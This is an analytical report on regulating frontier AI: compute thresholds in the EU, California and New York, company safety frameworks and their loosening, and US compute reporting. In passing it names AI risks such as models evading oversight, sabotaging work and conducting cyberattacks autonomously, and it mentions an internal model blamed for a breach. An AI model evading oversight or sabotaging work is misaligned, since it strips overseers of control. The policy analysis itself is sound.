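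Suppose a developer distills a smaller model from a 400-billion-parameter parent that took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The developer uses the parent to write a trillion tokens of text, which takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. It then trains the smaller model, which has 50 billion parameters, on ten trillion tokens, including the new text, for another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The smaller model's official total is 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU threshold, although it may have inherited much of its ability from a parent far above it.

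The count also leaves out the ability that models gain from reasoning at run time. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes how models that use more compute to work through a problem have gained qualitatively new abilities. OpenAI's o3, for example, solved over 25 per cent of the problems in a hard mathematics benchmark, where earlier models had solved 2 per cent. Training a model to reason counts towards the threshold, but the compute it uses for each answer does not, so the official total is the same whether the model reasons for ten seconds or an hour.

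If these premises hold, some future model could be dangerous and still fall below the threshold. This is a defect in the law only if danger depends on what a model can do, not on how it ranks against its rivals. The EU's category depends on rank, because the Commission expects the bar for high-impact capabilities to move as models improve. A model that only matched the leaders of 2025 might therefore fall outside the category in 2027, although it would be just as capable. One defence of this approach is that an old ability adds little danger once stronger models, and protections against them, are common. This defence is more persuasive for hacking, where a software patch can close a hole within days, than for biological weapons, where a vaccine may take much longer.

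California's legislature accepted part of the argument when it passed SB 53, acknowledging in the bill's findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary. Actual cases of this risk are harder to identify, partly because developers seldom publish their training compute. For example, it is not publicly known whether the internal model mainly responsible for the 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face was above California's compute threshold.

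### Compute as a first filter

A compute threshold can serve as a first filter even if compute doesn't measure danger well, because the filter only has to select, early and with little effort, the models that deserve a closer look. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but prefers it because it combines model size and data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. That number is also available before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model.

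In the EU, a provider whose harmless model crosses the compute threshold has a strong incentive to contest the presumption. The Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, but only if it learns enough about the model to act. Such a model triggers no compute notification, so the Commission must rely on its own inquiries or an alert from the scientific panel. Which models the director can cover therefore depends partly on what the detector finds.

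Article 51 also obliges the Commission to change the threshold when necessary, but it is not obvious whether to raise or lower it. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower it, while growth in computing power is a reason to raise it. Kolt and colleagues report that the compute used to train models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At a fourfold rate, training runs become ten times larger in about 20 months, so a fixed threshold soon covers models that are far from the frontier. Changing one number can't address both problems, though adding a second threshold based on a different measure might. The Commission has mentioned adding thresholds as an option, but in July 2026 the figure was still 10²⁵.

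In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and the legislature would then have to act on them. In the meantime, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would stay outside the definition even if every expert agreed that it was dangerous. Unlike the EU, California has no second way to cover a model that its filter misses, so the filter argument is much weaker there.

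### Internal models

Legal duties that began only at release would miss some models, even if capability could be measured perfectly. A company can use a model internally for months to write code or do research, and that model may be more capable than any it sells.

It is disputed whether the AI Act covers models that have not been placed on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

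The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It dates a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, and expects the provider to estimate the compute before that run begins and to give notice if the total will cross the threshold. A provider developing a model for European customers would therefore have duties long before its release. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an article from the legal research organisation LawAI, some authors agree that such a model must comply from the start of development, and that only enforcement has to wait for the launch. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market also include internal use in processes that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU.

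It is hard to tell whether the rules cover a model that its developer never intends to sell. If the model writes and maintains the code of a chatbot with European customers, and the developer could not run the chatbot without it, the Commission's example plausibly applies. Now suppose the model only designs training methods for its successors. No current product depends on it, and it makes no decisions about anyone in Europe. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market, and a company that uses its own model in this way does not supply it to anyone.

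The Commission's guidelines don't bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. For a pure research model, the narrow reading looks stronger. Even LawAI, which prefers to read the Act in light of its purpose, is unsure whether the Act could support incident reporting for purely internal models that have effects in the EU.

The state laws are clearer. Their definition of a frontier model does not depend on release, and a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a large enough training run. A large developer's published framework must address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York will also forbid large developers to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure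 statement. A few duties, such as publishing a report on a new model, still begin only when the developer supplies the model to others.

The two gaps can overlap, as these hypothetical models show.

| Model | EU AI Act | California, and New York from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, released | Presumed to have systemic risk | Covered |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, internal only | Disputed | Covered |
| 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, released | Presumed to have systemic risk | Not covered |
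| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, internal only | Disputed | Not covered |
| 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, distilled and released | Basic duties only, unless designated | Not covered |

The internal model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP may fall outside all three laws. It used too little compute to be covered by the state laws, and on the narrow reading the EU law does not cover it until somebody places it on the market.

### Duties attached to the developer

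One way to narrow both gaps is to use the threshold to select companies and then apply duties to all their models. LawAI recommends this for incident reporting in California. Under its proposal, a frontier developer would have to report qualifying incidents involving any of its foundation models, whether released, internal or still in training. SB 53 currently encourages but does not require reports on models below the threshold.

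For incident reports, the change adds little work, because a company whose small models cause no incidents has nothing to report. Extending every duty in the same way would be more wasteful, since a developer might have to produce a catastrophic-risk assessment for a model that transcribes speech. The proposal also leaves out newcomers. A company counts as a frontier developer only after it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the rules would not cover an efficient rival that kept every run below that line, or anyone who modified a published model using little compute.

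Catching the efficient rival would require a different test of the company itself, such as its annual spending on AI research or its total compute across all runs. SB 53 already lists questions for the Department of Technology to consider when it reviews the definitions: whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Revenue meets all three criteria well, especially for companies with audited accounts, but it is a poor measure of danger, and a test based on revenue alone would cover a supermarket chain. Research spending tracks the risk more closely but is harder to check, and a company could divide it among subsidiaries unless the law added their spending together, as California already does with revenue.

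### Perplexity as a yardstick

A legislature could also base the threshold on a model's performance instead of the resources used to build it. One possible measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token of a text before seeing it, then over n tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave the three tokens of a very short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, meaning that on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

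One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it measures a result of training, so a developer with a more efficient algorithm isn't exempt. Developers can also forecast it to some extent, because its logarithm, cross-entropy loss, falls in a regular way as models, datasets and training compute grow. But Kolt and colleagues point out that the specific abilities a model acquires, which are what regulators worry about, are much harder to predict.

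A developer might also game the measure by making a model slightly worse at predicting the test text while leaving its other skills intact. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers and finished tasks, is a bigger problem because it can make a model far more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A threshold based on perplexity would miss these gains and might even push companies towards reinforcement learning, whereas the compute thresholds in California, New York and the EU at least count the operations it uses.

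## Setting standards: what developers must do

A rule that covers the right models does little good unless it requires something that would make them safer. Legislatures set broad duties, such as assessing risk, which expert groups and standards bodies turn into procedures. Companies usually decide the details that matter most in practice, such as which test result makes a model too dangerous to release.

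Legislatures also take ideas from companies. The research centre GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), describes company safety policies as a foundation for the frontier laws of California and New York and for the EU AI Act. The companies that must now publish safety frameworks therefore created much of the template for them.

### The EU's duties for the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with systemic risk, from evaluation to incident reporting. The evaluations must use state-of-the-art methods and include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour (RGPD, *Article 55*). The article sets no level of risk above which a model must stay off the market.

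The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the detailed requirements. Independent experts led the nine-month drafting, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company that signs the Code must write a framework describing how it will manage risk, and finalise it at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. It must then fully assess each model before release and run lighter tests at other points in the model's life.

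The assessment begins with a list of risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The provider adds any other systemic risks it finds and writes scenarios for each, such as criminals using the model to shut down a hospital's network.

The next step is analysis, in which the provider gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how each scenario could lead to harm, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. Some of the tests must be open-ended, to look for unexpected abilities. The estimate may be a range of percentages and euros, but it may also be a single word such as "moderate".

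The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each compulsory risk, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. It must also explain how it uses the tiers to judge acceptability, and must add a safety margin for testing errors and later improvements to the model.

Suppose a provider decides that a model reaches a cyber tier if it succeeds in 50 per cent of simulated attacks on a well-defended company network. Its new model succeeds in 35 per cent. The provider adds a safety margin of ten points, which makes 45 per cent, and concludes that the model is below the tier. With a margin of 20 points, the same model would be above it. The Code requires a margin, but the provider chooses the size of the margin, the simulated attacks and the 50 per cent threshold.

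If the risk is unacceptable, the provider may not proceed until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. It can filter what users type and what the model answers, limit access to vetted customers, or withhold or recall the model. It must also protect the model against theft, and it sets the standard of protection itself by naming the attackers it intends to keep out.

Finally, the provider reports to the AI Office. It must justify its decision to proceed, state what would undermine that justification, and include the relevant test results with at least five random samples from each evaluation. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a provider acting in good faith may deliver the full version up to 15 business days later. The Office may therefore see the detailed case for a model's safety only after customers have begun using the model.

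### Who decides what risk is acceptable

In the EU, the provider makes the first decision on acceptable risk, by design. The third draft of the Code removed key performance indicators and had providers define the criteria for an acceptable risk (LexisNexis, 2025). The equivalent for pesticides would be letting each grower propose a residue limit and explain to the inspector why it was safe.

The Code constrains a provider's choice of tiers. The tiers must be measurable, and the provider must justify its criteria as well as apply them. It must also keep its framework at least state-of-the-art. But the Code's glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as best, so the industry partly sets its own standard. If every company used a lenient cyber tier, the AI Office would have to argue from first principles that all of them were wrong.

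The AI Office can reject a provider's risk tiers. The Code does not treat a signature, or even adherence, as conclusive evidence of compliance, and the Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If the Office rejected a provider's tiers and enforced the rejection, it would in effect set the risk level itself. Until then, each company is largely held to the standard it wrote.

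By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Providers that refuse to sign still have the same legal duties. Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Commission's guidelines suggest that such a provider compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps.

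### Technical standards for high-risk systems

For high-risk systems, the EU relies on harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The legislature states the goal, and engineers work out how to measure it. A company that follows a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. This method has worked for decades for toys and machinery.

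This second step is very important for AI because the Act's wording is loose. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 12 per cent of qualified men and 18 per cent of qualified women, the Act gives no figure for deciding whether that is appropriate. A good standard would at least specify how to measure the two error rates, so that a provider could not choose the method that made them look closest.

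In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. According to the Commission, consultations in 2025 revealed problems that it needed to address before the Act could work. This led to the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems generally, a delay of sixteen months, and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, a delay of twelve months.

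The delay is arguably orderly, because the duties are already law, the new dates are fixed, and companies can prepare. Applying the rules without standards would have forced thousands of firms to guess what "appropriate" meant, and each national authority might have interpreted it differently. For some biometric systems, a provider can assess itself only if it follows harmonised standards. Without them it must use an outside assessor, and there might not have been enough of those.

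But regulators cannot enforce these duties until December 2027, however competent their inspectors are. If the hiring tool goes on sale in March 2027, discrimination and data-protection law will apply to it, but the AI Act will not require its maker to have tested it for bias. The Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The delay therefore adds sixteen months of products to the exempt group, and some of them may stay in use for years.

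The director has failed here, though temporarily. The standards bodies were late, and the legislature then chose to wait for them. The Act allowed the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if standards did not arrive on time. The Code of Practice shows that a small group of experts can produce a usable text in nine months, although a harmonised standard has to be more precise because it carries more legal weight. The delay will have achieved something if the standards are ready well before December 2027, but a second postponement would be much harder to defend.

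### Publishing and following a framework in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what mitigations it applies, and how it reviews its assessments and mitigations before release or extensive internal use. It must also cover outside assessors, protection of the model against theft, incident response, internal governance, and how the developer takes account of national and international standards.

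The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and expert-level help with making a weapon of mass destruction. But the law does not specify how likely such an incident must be, or how dangerous a test result must be, before a developer has to stop.

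This gives careful developers an incentive to promise less. Suppose one company promises not to release any model that completes even one of ten listed attacks, while another promises to "consider appropriate safeguards" in such a case. Both then release models that complete two attacks. The first company has broken its framework and faces a fine of up to $1 million, while the second may have complied. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the second company cannot claim to have run tests it did not run, but the law does not penalise modest promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) add in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

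A developer may also rewrite its framework. California requires a review at least once a year, and a developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need the state's approval. New York's amended RAISE Act follows the same model. The amendments removed a provision, included in the version the legislature passed in June 2025, that would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That provision would have given a court some basis for deciding that a developer's own standard was too low.

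### Company thresholds for cyber attack

Company policies supply the numbers and definitions that the laws leave open. Three of these policies differ considerably on cyber attacks.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of cyber capability. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. It reaches "Critical" if it can, for instance, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A "High" model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" model also needs them during development.

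The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a single cyber threshold. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This threshold is closer to what a regulator cares about than a list of skills, but it is harder to test because the harm depends on who the attackers are and how well their victims defend themselves.

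Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyber attack. Its four thresholds cover help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems that could sabotage important work, and the automation of research. Anthropic restricts the policy to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with legal requirements in separate documents. Because Anthropic has signed the Code, it must still give the AI Office a framework with measurable cyber tiers.

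A model that can find and exploit flaws in ordinary business software on its own, but cannot break into well-protected critical systems, would probably be rated "High" under OpenAI's policy and need safeguards before release. Under Google DeepMind's policy, staff would have to judge whether the extra harm was severe. Under Anthropic's voluntary policy, the model would cross no threshold unless its skills also made sabotage or automated research possible. Anthropic could still restrict the model, but the policy would not require it to.

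### Which commitments changed in 2025 and 2026

All three companies rewrote their policies during these two years, as did xAI. The table lists the main changes.

| Company and date | Change | Direction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; split the AI research threshold in two | Clearer and broader | To show which abilities need stronger safeguards |
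| OpenAI, April 2025 | Allowed itself to adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Looser | The risk landscape may change |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard must stop | Looser | The danger at that level did not warrant it |
| xAI, August 2025 | Replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments; dropped a promise of outside testing of safeguards | Looser | No clear reason |
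| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Merged two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks into one without; allowed comparison with rivals' risks | Looser | No clear reason |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Removed its commitment to pause regardless of what rivals do; added regular risk reports | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure | Rivals' conduct, unclear test results, lack of government action |

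Some of these changes also made standards stricter. Google DeepMind's new version added harmful manipulation to its list, making it the only company in the study by Stelling and colleagues to cover all four risk areas the study looked for. However, the old version's threshold for automated research gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration, while the new version refers only to "historical rates", without a number.

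Anthropic's rewrite in February 2026 was the most important because its earlier policy had been the firmest. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not unconditionally promise to follow those recommendations.

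In a post, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected, governments had moved slowly, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Even the research organisation RAND considered the highest level of protection against theft "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

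Anthropic now promises to delay development or release in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, in which case Anthropic will match them. Neither promise applies if Anthropic has two close rivals, one careful and one careless, because it is not safely ahead and not all its competitors are careful. A firm is under the most pressure to cut corners in this situation, which is also the one Anthropic gives as its reason for the rewrite.

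Anthropic can still choose to pause, and in November 2026 it stopped the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also accepted new constraints. The board and an outside trust must approve the risk report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparison with rivals' risks.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. The earlier policy was less absolute than this criticism implies, since the May 2025 version already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, as Stelling and colleagues note. Version 3 turned that exception into the general rule. This was still a large retreat, because most readers had reasonably taken the main promise at face value.

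Small changes of definition can also matter. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research partly depends on a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI's help, but AI keeps it at the old pace. AI has then doubled the rate compared with what it would otherwise have been. The July 2026 revision makes clear that this does not cross the threshold, because the trend would be likely to continue rather than accelerate. That reading is defensible for a clause meant to catch runaway progress, but the same threshold also determines when a model is "highly capable", and therefore when both promises to delay apply and when a heavily redacted risk report needs outside review.

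Anthropic plans another framework, on the pace of AI development, by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### How the policies score

Stelling and colleagues, all from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They sorted the criteria into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing risks, treating risks and governing the process. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency.

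The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic came first with 34 and OpenAI second with 33, while Google DeepMind scored 20 and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 54. Much of the shortfall therefore reflects choices, since it consists of commitments that at least one competitor had already made.

The lowest of these ceilings, 39 per cent, was for analysing and evaluating risk, the part closest to setting a standard. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining, in terms that outsiders could verify, how much risk they would tolerate. They used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. Nine scored zero on commitments to look for kinds of risk they had not already listed. OpenAI's first framework had included a team to do this, but its later version did not.

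Small differences between companies' scores mean little. Meta scored 21 per cent overall, one point above Google DeepMind, because its policy described more explicitly how harm might come about. Google DeepMind led by 27 to 20 on treating risks, so a modest change in the weights would have reversed their order. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. The study assessed Anthropic's policy as it stood in May 2025, before the company removed its commitment to pause.

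Other assessments measure different things. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index that covers companies' conduct and research as well as their policies. The summer 2025 edition used 33 indicators in six areas. It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and ranked Google DeepMind above Meta. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the elements that company policies have in common but does not score them. It has also published a framework template that follows the steps of the EU Code, with placeholders for companies to fill in (METR, 2025).

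Scores based on published policies are weak evidence of how companies behave, but more direct evidence about the director, since a published policy is itself the standard. Outsiders cannot show that a company has taken too much risk by its own standard if they can't tell from its policy how much is too much.

### Should companies write their own test?

Companies that write their own standards have a financial interest in passing them. A threshold doesn't constrain a company while its models are far below it. Once a model comes close, the company has billions at stake and can still rewrite the threshold. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied that standard to a model. It may have had a sound reason, but outsiders have no good way to tell whether such a change is justified or just convenient for the company.

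Defenders of letting developers set their own standards reply that nobody else knows enough to do it. Anthropic's account of its biology tests supports this. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. If a legislature had written the quick tests into law in 2023, it would now be enforcing tests that no longer measure danger.

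The other part of the defence is speed. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The Commission requested the EU's high-risk standards four months before the first version, but they will have no legal effect until the end of 2027. Some of Anthropic's revisions corrected mistakes, such as an ambiguous definition that readers noticed in 2026. Those mistakes would have remained in a standard that nobody could change for four years.

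These arguments justify giving companies a large role in designing tests. They are less convincing on how much danger the public should accept, because that is not a technical question. Aviation regulators require each catastrophic failure condition to be extremely improbable, by convention about one in a billion per flight hour, and manufacturers work out how to show that an aircraft meets this standard. A legislature could set a comparable limit for AI and leave the proof to developers. But engineers can estimate failure rates for aircraft parts from long experience, whereas nobody can yet say with much confidence whether a model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by one in a thousand or one in a million. A numerical limit would be premature if developers could meet it by choosing favourable assumptions.

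A more practical division would let companies propose thresholds and revise them quickly, but require an outside body to approve any change that loosened them. The EU is closest to this, because the Code requires companies to log how and why each framework has changed and to give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days. California requires companies to explain their changes but has no one to approve them. Approval would slow some useful corrections, though a body with technical staff could deal with most of them in weeks.

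Competition is a further reason for outside approval. Anthropic argues in its policy that one company cannot keep the risk low while others race ahead, and that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether that case is good enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for legislation as well as the company's own voluntary steps. If Anthropic is right about this pressure, a better-written company policy will have limited effect, because a firm that follows it may lose its lead to one that does not, whereas a legislature can bind both.

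## Gathering information: training runs and chips

A government can enforce a compute threshold only if it knows how much compute a company has used, and usually only the company knows that. Compute reporting is mainly meant to give the government that figure, along with the location of the machines capable of that much computation.

| Duty | Who reports | What and when | Who can check | Status in December 2026 |
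|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reports on training runs and clusters | Developers and owners of clusters | Runs above 10²⁶ operations and clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, every quarter | Commerce Department | Order revoked, detailed rule never finalised |
| US cloud reports | Cloud companies | Foreign customers' large training runs | Commerce Department | Never took effect |
| EU notification | Model providers | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, within two weeks | AI Office | In force |
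| US chip export licences | Exporters | Buyer, destination and use, before shipment | Commerce Department | In force for restricted chips and destinations |

### The American scheme and its thresholds

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring two kinds of report (Section 4.2; Federal Register, 2023). Companies developing the most capable general-purpose models had to describe their training plans, say who held the finished model's weights (its trained parameters), explain how they protected both from theft, and report the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the President collect information about industries that matter to national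 defence.

Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters whose machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format then most common for training, so a cluster at the reporting threshold would have held about 100,000 of them. In practice, training runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of the theoretical maximum. A cluster of this size would therefore perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. But the order did not specify a number format, and an H100 runs about twice as fast in a less precise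 one. An owner of 60,000 chips could thus have calculated either 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is below the threshold, or 1.2 × 10²⁰, which is above it.

Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as likely developers on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The proposal kept the 10²⁶ and 10²⁰ figures but raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. It also no longer required the machines to be in a single data centre, so a developer could not avoid reporting by spreading a cluster across several buildings. Biological models were to have a separate survey.

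Each quarter, a company would email Commerce about any run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. Commerce would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop emailing Commerce.

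This schedule suited long-planned projects. A company that intended in April to start a run in August would have to report it by 15 April. But a company might file its April notice, decide on 20 April to train on a cluster it already owned, and begin the next day. At the rate above, it would pass 10²⁶ operations around 20 May. Its next notice would not be due until 15 July, so Commerce's first questions would arrive about two months after the run had crossed the threshold.

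Commerce would have relied mostly on what companies told it. The Defense Production Act lets the government inspect records and premises and take sworn testimony, so officials could have checked a suspicious answer. But the proposal did not provide for routine inspections or require an outside auditor to confirm the figures. It also promised confidentiality, which would have protected trade secrets but kept rivals, researchers and journalists from spotting errors.

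Even seven months after the survey, Commerce gave only a vague estimate of how many companies exceeded the thresholds, between zero and 15. It may have known the exact number and withheld it. But it cited a count by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the resources behind AI models from public evidence, to support its statement that the lowest threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

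### The end of the scheme

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The notes to the U.S. Code list the revocation as one part of Executive Order 14148. The revocation immediately stopped the main duties on developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025), and IAPP reported that it also halted the proposed rulemaking. The public comment period had closed three months earlier, but the U.S. Department of Commerce had not issued a final rule. The AGORA archive still lists the proposal as not enacted.

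The quarterly system therefore never operated. The January 2024 survey did take place, but its answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them against the models that companies later released to see whether the companies told the truth.

An executive order is a fragile basis for a detector because the next president can revoke it without the vote in Congress needed to repeal a statute. The Defense Production Act did not depend on Biden's order, so a later president could direct Commerce to use it again as long as Congress keeps the relevant powers in force.

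Trump's own order on advanced AI, signed on 2 June 2026, did not restore the duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which companies let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before wider release. Officials use classified tests to select models by their ability in cyber attack and defence instead of by training compute. The Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* also contrasts the order with Biden's, which required developers above a compute threshold to report, but considers the new order the broader federal intervention.

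The administration also has an accord with the leading developers. On 3 December 2026, its AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month. An auditor with access to a company's training records could in principle check its compute figures, but the accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

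That leaves no general federal duty to report a large training run or computing cluster. California's law covers developers based on how much compute they use, but does not require them to report the amount.

Bills before Congress could change this. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to publish information about their models, undergo independent audits and report incidents (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce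 Department with power to block dangerous models.

The SAFE draft has the clearest connection to compute. It would let federal officials require companies to set and obey limits on the "inputs to the development of frontier models", and training compute is the most obvious input to limit. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

### Notification in the European Union

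Unlike the United States, the EU requires providers to notify the government, in this case the Commission. The two-week deadline can run from the provider's own forecast, so notice should often arrive before the model exists. Under the American proposal, officials could have waited a whole quarter.

The Commission's guidelines allow two methods of estimation. One counts the operations that the model's design requires, as in the rule of thumb based on parameters and tokens. The other starts from the hardware:

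C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the maximum speed of each chip and U the average share of that speed actually achieved. For 10,000 chips with a maximum of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation,

C = 10⁴ × (2.592 × 10⁶) × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 35 per cent utilisation, the same run comes to 9.1 × 10²⁴ and falls below the threshold. An outsider may be able to find out roughly how many chips a company owns and what each can do. But the length of the run and the utilisation rate are in the company's own logs, and near the threshold these figures can determine whether a run crosses it. The Commission's 30 per cent tolerance makes a small understatement even harder to challenge.

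The AI Office can request those logs and other documents from a provider and, under conditions set out in the Act, gain access to a model to evaluate it. A provider that fails to notify risks a fine. But the Office has to suspect something before it uses these powers. The Act places no similar duty on the cloud company that rents out the chips or the manufacturer that sold them, so the Office has no second report to compare with the provider's.

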